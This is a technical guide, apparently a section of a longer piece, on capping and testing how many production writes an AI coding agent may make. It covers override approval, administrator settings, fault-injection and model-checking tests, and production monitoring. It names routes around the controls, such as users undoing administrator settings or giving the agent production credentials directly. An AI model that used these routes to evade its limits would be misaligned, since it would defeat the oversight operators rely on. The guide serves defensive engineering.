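Even a careful trial can miss rare problems. If one session in 200 would get a wrongful refusal, a trial of 100 sessions has a 61% chance of including none. A trial without enforcement also can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal. If a session makes 35 writes under a cap of 20, the log shows 15 that would have been blocked, but a real refusal at the twenty-first might have led the agent to stop, ask for help or find a solution that needed fewer writes. The operator should test those reactions separately before turning enforcement on.

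### Limits that one person can't disable

The engineer dealing with the incident is the one most tempted to switch off the cap. The shop can require a second person to approve any override above five writes, and keep the cap's settings where neither the engineer nor the agent can change them alone.

Coding agents have settings that administrators control, but some are easier to override than others. In Claude Code, an administrator can set a default permission mode for a whole organisation. Users may still be able to change modes during a session, so the administrator should check this. In Qwen Code, the system settings file overrides each user's settings, but environment variables and command-line arguments override the system file. A user who controls how the program starts may therefore be able to undo some of the administrator's choices.

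A second approver may be asleep or may approve without looking. Approvers may also tolerate bypasses, since superiors in the German survey often knew about defeated safeguards and let them stay that way. If the process is too slow, the engineer may give the agent production credentials directly, which removes the enforcement point along with the cap. It's better to give engineers a quick, small override that the system records than to leave a complete bypass as their only option.

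### Limits that should stop work whatever the cost

Some people object to loosening limits to keep operators happy. In the German survey, 81.4% of respondents said people should never tolerate the defeating of safeguards. On this view, a safety limit exists for the rare case where carrying on would be disastrous, and is worth the frustration it causes. Loosening a limit whenever people complain also teaches them that they can get limits loosened by complaining.

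Similarly, Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, and organisations can add their own absolute rules. But a user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally, so even these rules depend on who can turn them off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

Absolute limits are easiest to justify for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting customer data. For those actions, the shop should accept that the agent will sometimes stop when it could safely have continued.

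Strict rules still need enforcement. The respondents overwhelmingly rejected defeating safeguards, yet they estimated that it happened on more than a quarter of machines. As remedies, they most often chose safeguards that detect tampering or distinguish people from machinery (72.4%), followed by a clear commitment from management (66.9%). The shop's equivalent would be to keep the absolute limits few and narrow, withhold the agent's credentials for the actions they forbid, and alert someone outside the incident team whenever a limit is changed or disabled.

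## Test the limit under faults and judge whether it holds

The shop's agent could run for months before a reply gets lost at the wrong moment, so a few months without a problem are weak evidence that the cap holds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The usual solution is fault injection, which means deliberately causing the faults in a test system.

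### Keep a separate record of effects

The counter's final value is weak evidence that the limit held. In the earlier examples of lost updates and partitions, the totals looked valid because the bug that let extra writes through also kept them out of the count.

The test therefore needs a record of effects that the enforcement point can't change. In a test copy of the checkout system, the shop can add a table that gets a new row, with the request's key, in the same transaction as each change. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a fault-injection study separate from the CapLease work, used a similar arrangement. Comparing the record of effects with the agent software's own ledger reveals several kinds of failure:

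- **Duplicate:** one action had more than one effect.
- **Orphaned:** the effect happened, but the ledger has no final record of it.
- **Ambiguous:** the software can't tell whether the effect happened.
- **Unresolved:** the action is still unfinished after an attempt at recovery.

Counting only duplicates would miss some of these failures. When Xu switched off the step that runs after a crash to look up what happened, there were still no duplicates, but all 100 crashes that came just after an effect left the outcome ambiguous. At the shop, such a system would stay within its cap but lose part of its allowance with every crash.

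### Run the tests close to the cap

A script should send the requests instead of a model, so that every run is repeatable and reaches the cap. If the cap is 20 writes, each run can start with 18 settled writes and have workers A, B and C request two more each. That makes six requests for two remaining places, so a single uncounted write can take the agent over its limit. Without any fault, the run should end with 20 effects and four refusals. This fault-free run is necessary because a cap that refused every request would never exceed its limit in the other tests.

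If E is the number of real effects, the following must hold after every committed database change and every effect:

E ≤ S + R ≤ C

Checking only at the end can miss a bug. Suppose a request takes effect but its reply gets lost, and faulty recovery code refunds the reservation. E is now 19 and S + R is 18, so the check fails immediately, even if nobody uses the refunded write. The test should also fail if recovery refunds a `sent` action without proof that the request can't take effect later.

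The table gives the expected results if the checkout system honours idempotency keys:

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Let the write happen, then drop the reply | The retry returns the saved result; 20 effects |
| Late commit | Hold the request until its retry has succeeded, then deliver it | The checkout system ignores the late copy; 20 effects |
| Duplicate delivery | Deliver one request twice | The two copies have one effect; 20 effects in total |
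| Crash | Kill the enforcement point at each of seven points, from just before the reservation commits to just after settlement | At most 20 effects; recovery frees a write only if its row is still `reserved` or there is proof that it can't happen |
| Paused worker | Pause A before it marks its request as `sent`, let recovery cancel the action, then wake A | A's request never leaves; at most 20 effects |
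| Partition | Cut C off from the counter | C refuses, or uses only prepaid writes; at most 20 effects |
| Counter failover | Kill the primary just after it confirms a reservation | The new primary has the reservation, or the session stays blocked until someone checks the count |
| Resumed session | Restore a checkpoint saved after 12 writes | The count stays at 18, so at most two more writes go through |

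Each test also needs evidence that its fault occurred. In Xu's first round, 500 trials on each of two platforms were meant to lose or delay a reply, but Xu couldn't confirm from the logs that this had happened. Xu marked the results as unknown and ran a second round with better logging.

Crash tests need to trigger each crash at an exact point. Suppose a write takes ten seconds and a crash is dangerous only during one five-millisecond gap. A crash at a random moment has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting that gap, so 300 random crashes have only a 14% chance of hitting it at least once. Testing the gap takes only one run if the crash is deliberately triggered inside it. Xu and colleagues chose twelve such crash points for CapLease's kill-and-restart tests.

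Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, tested AI-written backend code by crashing it just before each database, file and email call and then running it again. Some of the code built its supposedly unique keys from the current time, so a rerun within the same second looked safe but one a second later didn't. They therefore set the clock ten minutes ahead for each rerun. The shop should do the same, so that its tests catch time-based keys that could fail in use.

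### Add a second fault, then change the settings

The seven crash points and seven other faults make 14 single-fault tests and 91 pairs. Running each pair in both orders takes about three hours at one minute per run.

Testing pairs of faults is useful because the second fault can interrupt recovery from the first. Suppose recovery lowers the reserved count in one transaction and marks the action as `cancelled` in another. After a single crash, recovery finishes and the count is right. But if recovery crashes between the two transactions, the next attempt lowers the count again, and the agent can make one more write than the limit allows.

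A full disk is also worth testing. When Xu caused errors in saving the evidence of an action, 75 of 100 trials on each platform stayed unresolved, because the system doesn't mark an action as complete without that evidence. This is safe, but the unresolved actions use up the allowance.

A system can also pass because of a setting that someone may later change. Python's standard SQLite library normally opens a transaction automatically before the first change to the data. In autocommit mode, it saves each statement's changes immediately unless the code opens a transaction itself. Mahmud and colleagues found that 54% of the database code that survived every crash in the normal mode left data half-updated in autocommit mode. Some of the failing code used a `with conn:` block, which looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in that mode.

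The shop's cap has the same weakness if the key and the reservation share a transaction only by default. The operator should repeat the tests in autocommit mode and with any other database settings the shop might use. Repeating them with the checkout system's key support switched off would also check the record of effects. Duplicate delivery should then push the agent over 20, and if the test doesn't report this, the record is faulty.

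### Break the limit on purpose

A test suite that has never failed may be unable to fail. Before each round of tests, Mahmud and colleagues ran their crash tests on 58 reference programs whose correct verdicts they already knew, 22 of them unsafe. The shop can similarly break one rule at a time and check that the right test fails:

| Deliberate bug | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Refund a reservation after a timeout | Late commit |
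| Read the count and update it in separate steps | Parallel requests, with a pause between the two steps |
| Retry under a new key without a new reservation | Lost reply |
| Store the count in the checkpoint | Resumed session |

Zhu and Wang tested the timeout refund that turned two payments into three. Their checker recalculated everything from saved database snapshots, without using any of the prototype's code. It reported that a sent request and an effect each had no reservation, and that the total exceeded the budget. They also tried 12 invalid operations, and the prototype rejected them all without changing its stored data.

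### What model checking adds

Fault tests cover only the orders of events that someone thought to try. Suppose one write is left, and workers A and B each check the count and then either write or stop. These four steps can happen in six orders. In four of them, both workers check before either writes, so the agent exceeds its cap if nothing reserves the write. A quick test might produce only the two safe orders, and adding a third worker raises the total number of orders to 90.

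A model checker is a program that tests whether a rule holds in every possible order of events. The developer writes the rule and describes the system's possible states and steps, often in a language called TLA+. *TraceFix* (2026), a system for repairing coordination between agents, uses a checker called TLC, which tries every order within set bounds. If the rule fails, TLC returns the steps that led to the failure.

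Zhu and Wang's main model has two units of budget and two workers. The workers can reserve, send, time out, crash, restart and transfer units, and requests can take effect late. The model checker TLC searched every state, up to 28 steps from the start, and found no violation. With the timeout refund added, a JavaScript version of the model took three steps to reach an unsafe refund and five to reach a late effect with no reservation.

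Developers can turn such a sequence into a fault test. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests agent protocols, saves each sequence that TLC finds and replays it against running software. It also checks each rule in a separate run, because TLC stops at the first violation and could otherwise miss later ones.

Bounded checking can miss bugs that need a larger system. For example, if a rule compares requests only in pairs, three workers can overspend together, but a model with two workers that each make one request at a time can't reveal this. Small models still find many real faults. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) justifies its small bounds by pointing out that recent incidents involved a single exposed endpoint or tool, not a large deployment.

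Checking a model also can't reveal a fault that the model has no way to represent. Zhu and Wang's main model stores exactly one location for each unit of budget, so a unit can never have two owners. Its check that units always add up is therefore partly true by construction, as they acknowledge. Their JavaScript version found the same number of states, but it encodes the same design and would repeat any mistake in it. To test for duplicate ownership, they used a separate model of delegation that can represent it. They also confirmed that this model allows a legitimate merge of two budgets, since a model that blocked every merge would look safe too.

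The biggest gap is that the model may not match the software. *Specula* (2026) compares its system for building TLA+ models from code with a coding agent that has the standard TLA+ tools. The agent's models scored 100% for syntax but 75% for matching the code. A wrong rule can also cause false alarms. In one case, the model checker reported a violation because the rule assumed a certificate check that the protocol did not guarantee.

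Zhu and Wang's crash tests on real databases partly fill this gap. Their checker examined every saved snapshot, but the tests ran on one machine and didn't include transfers between databases.

A mathematical proof can cover any number of workers. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes tools that let AI agents write such proofs, using model checkers to test ideas quickly and a proof system to confirm the result. Zhu and Wang proved their rules by hand, assuming, among other things, that the agent has no other route to production. The proof doesn't apply if the shop's agent has a second set of credentials.

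### How many clean runs are enough

Some faults depend on timing that nobody can control exactly, so the shop should also run many tests with random delays. Suppose each run has probability p of exceeding the cap. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

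If a test has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 sessions in 10,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 50 hours at a minute each. If a run fails, the count starts again after the fix.

The runs have to be independent, because repeating an identical test, even 300 times, mostly checks that the test is repeatable. In Xu's second round, the full system produced no duplicates in 100 trials on each platform, which suggests an upper bound of 3% on the duplicate rate. But those trials reused 12 cases, and counting each case once gives a bound of 22%. Xu warns against treating the repeats as separate evidence.

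The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the runs. If one ordinary session in 50 has a lost reply, 300 sessions include about six. Even if the limit holds in all six, the failure rate after a lost reply could be as high as 39%. None of these figures apply to an attacker, who can deliberately cause a sequence that fails every time.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The shop's 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence if it judged them clean only by the counter's own total.

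### What to watch in production

Testing can't cover every change to the agent, the database or the checkout system, so the shop should keep measuring after launch.

Once a day, the shop can match the checkout system's history against the table of actions by key. If an effect has no matching action, either something bypassed the enforcement point or the counter lost a reservation, and both are reasons to stop the session. An action charged to the limit with no matching effect is safe but wastes allowance. Zhu and Wang recommend tracking uncertain and forfeited amounts separately from confirmed use, so that operators can tell free allowance from stuck allowance.

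The age of the oldest unsettled reservation (an action still marked `sent`) matters more than the average age, because a retry is safe only until the service deletes the idempotency key. If the service keeps keys for 30 minutes, an alert after 15 minutes leaves time to resolve the action.

**Refusals by cause.** A sudden rise in refusals may come from a retry bug or a failing counter. Months without a refusal may mean the cap is generous or isn't working. The shop can check whether the cap works by regularly running a dummy session with a cap of one and requesting two harmless writes.

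The shop should track **time with the limit off**, including log-only periods, outages in which the limit fails open, and sessions that start without a limit. It should count the affected sessions as well as the hours, since operators are most likely to switch the limit off during incidents.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to any system that claims to limit an agent's actions:

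| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What counts as one action, and when does a session end? | A written definition, and a resumed session that keeps its count |
| Can the agent act without passing the enforcement point? | A list of every credential and route, and failed attempts to get around the check |
| Does the system reserve before it acts? | The reservation code, and a test with more parallel calls than the cap allows |
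| What happens to a reservation after a timeout? | A late-commit test in which the reservation stays in place |
| Does each receiving service recognise repeated requests? | The result of sending one request twice, and the service's key expiry time |
| Can a failover lose a confirmed reservation? | The replication settings, and a test that kills the primary just after it confirms one |
| What do workers do when they can't reach the counter? | The configured setting, and a partition test |
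| Do the tests fail when someone breaks the limit? | Results for deliberate bugs, checked against a separate record of effects |
| Who can switch the limit off, and how often do they? | The list of people with permission, and a log of overrides and hours without enforcement |
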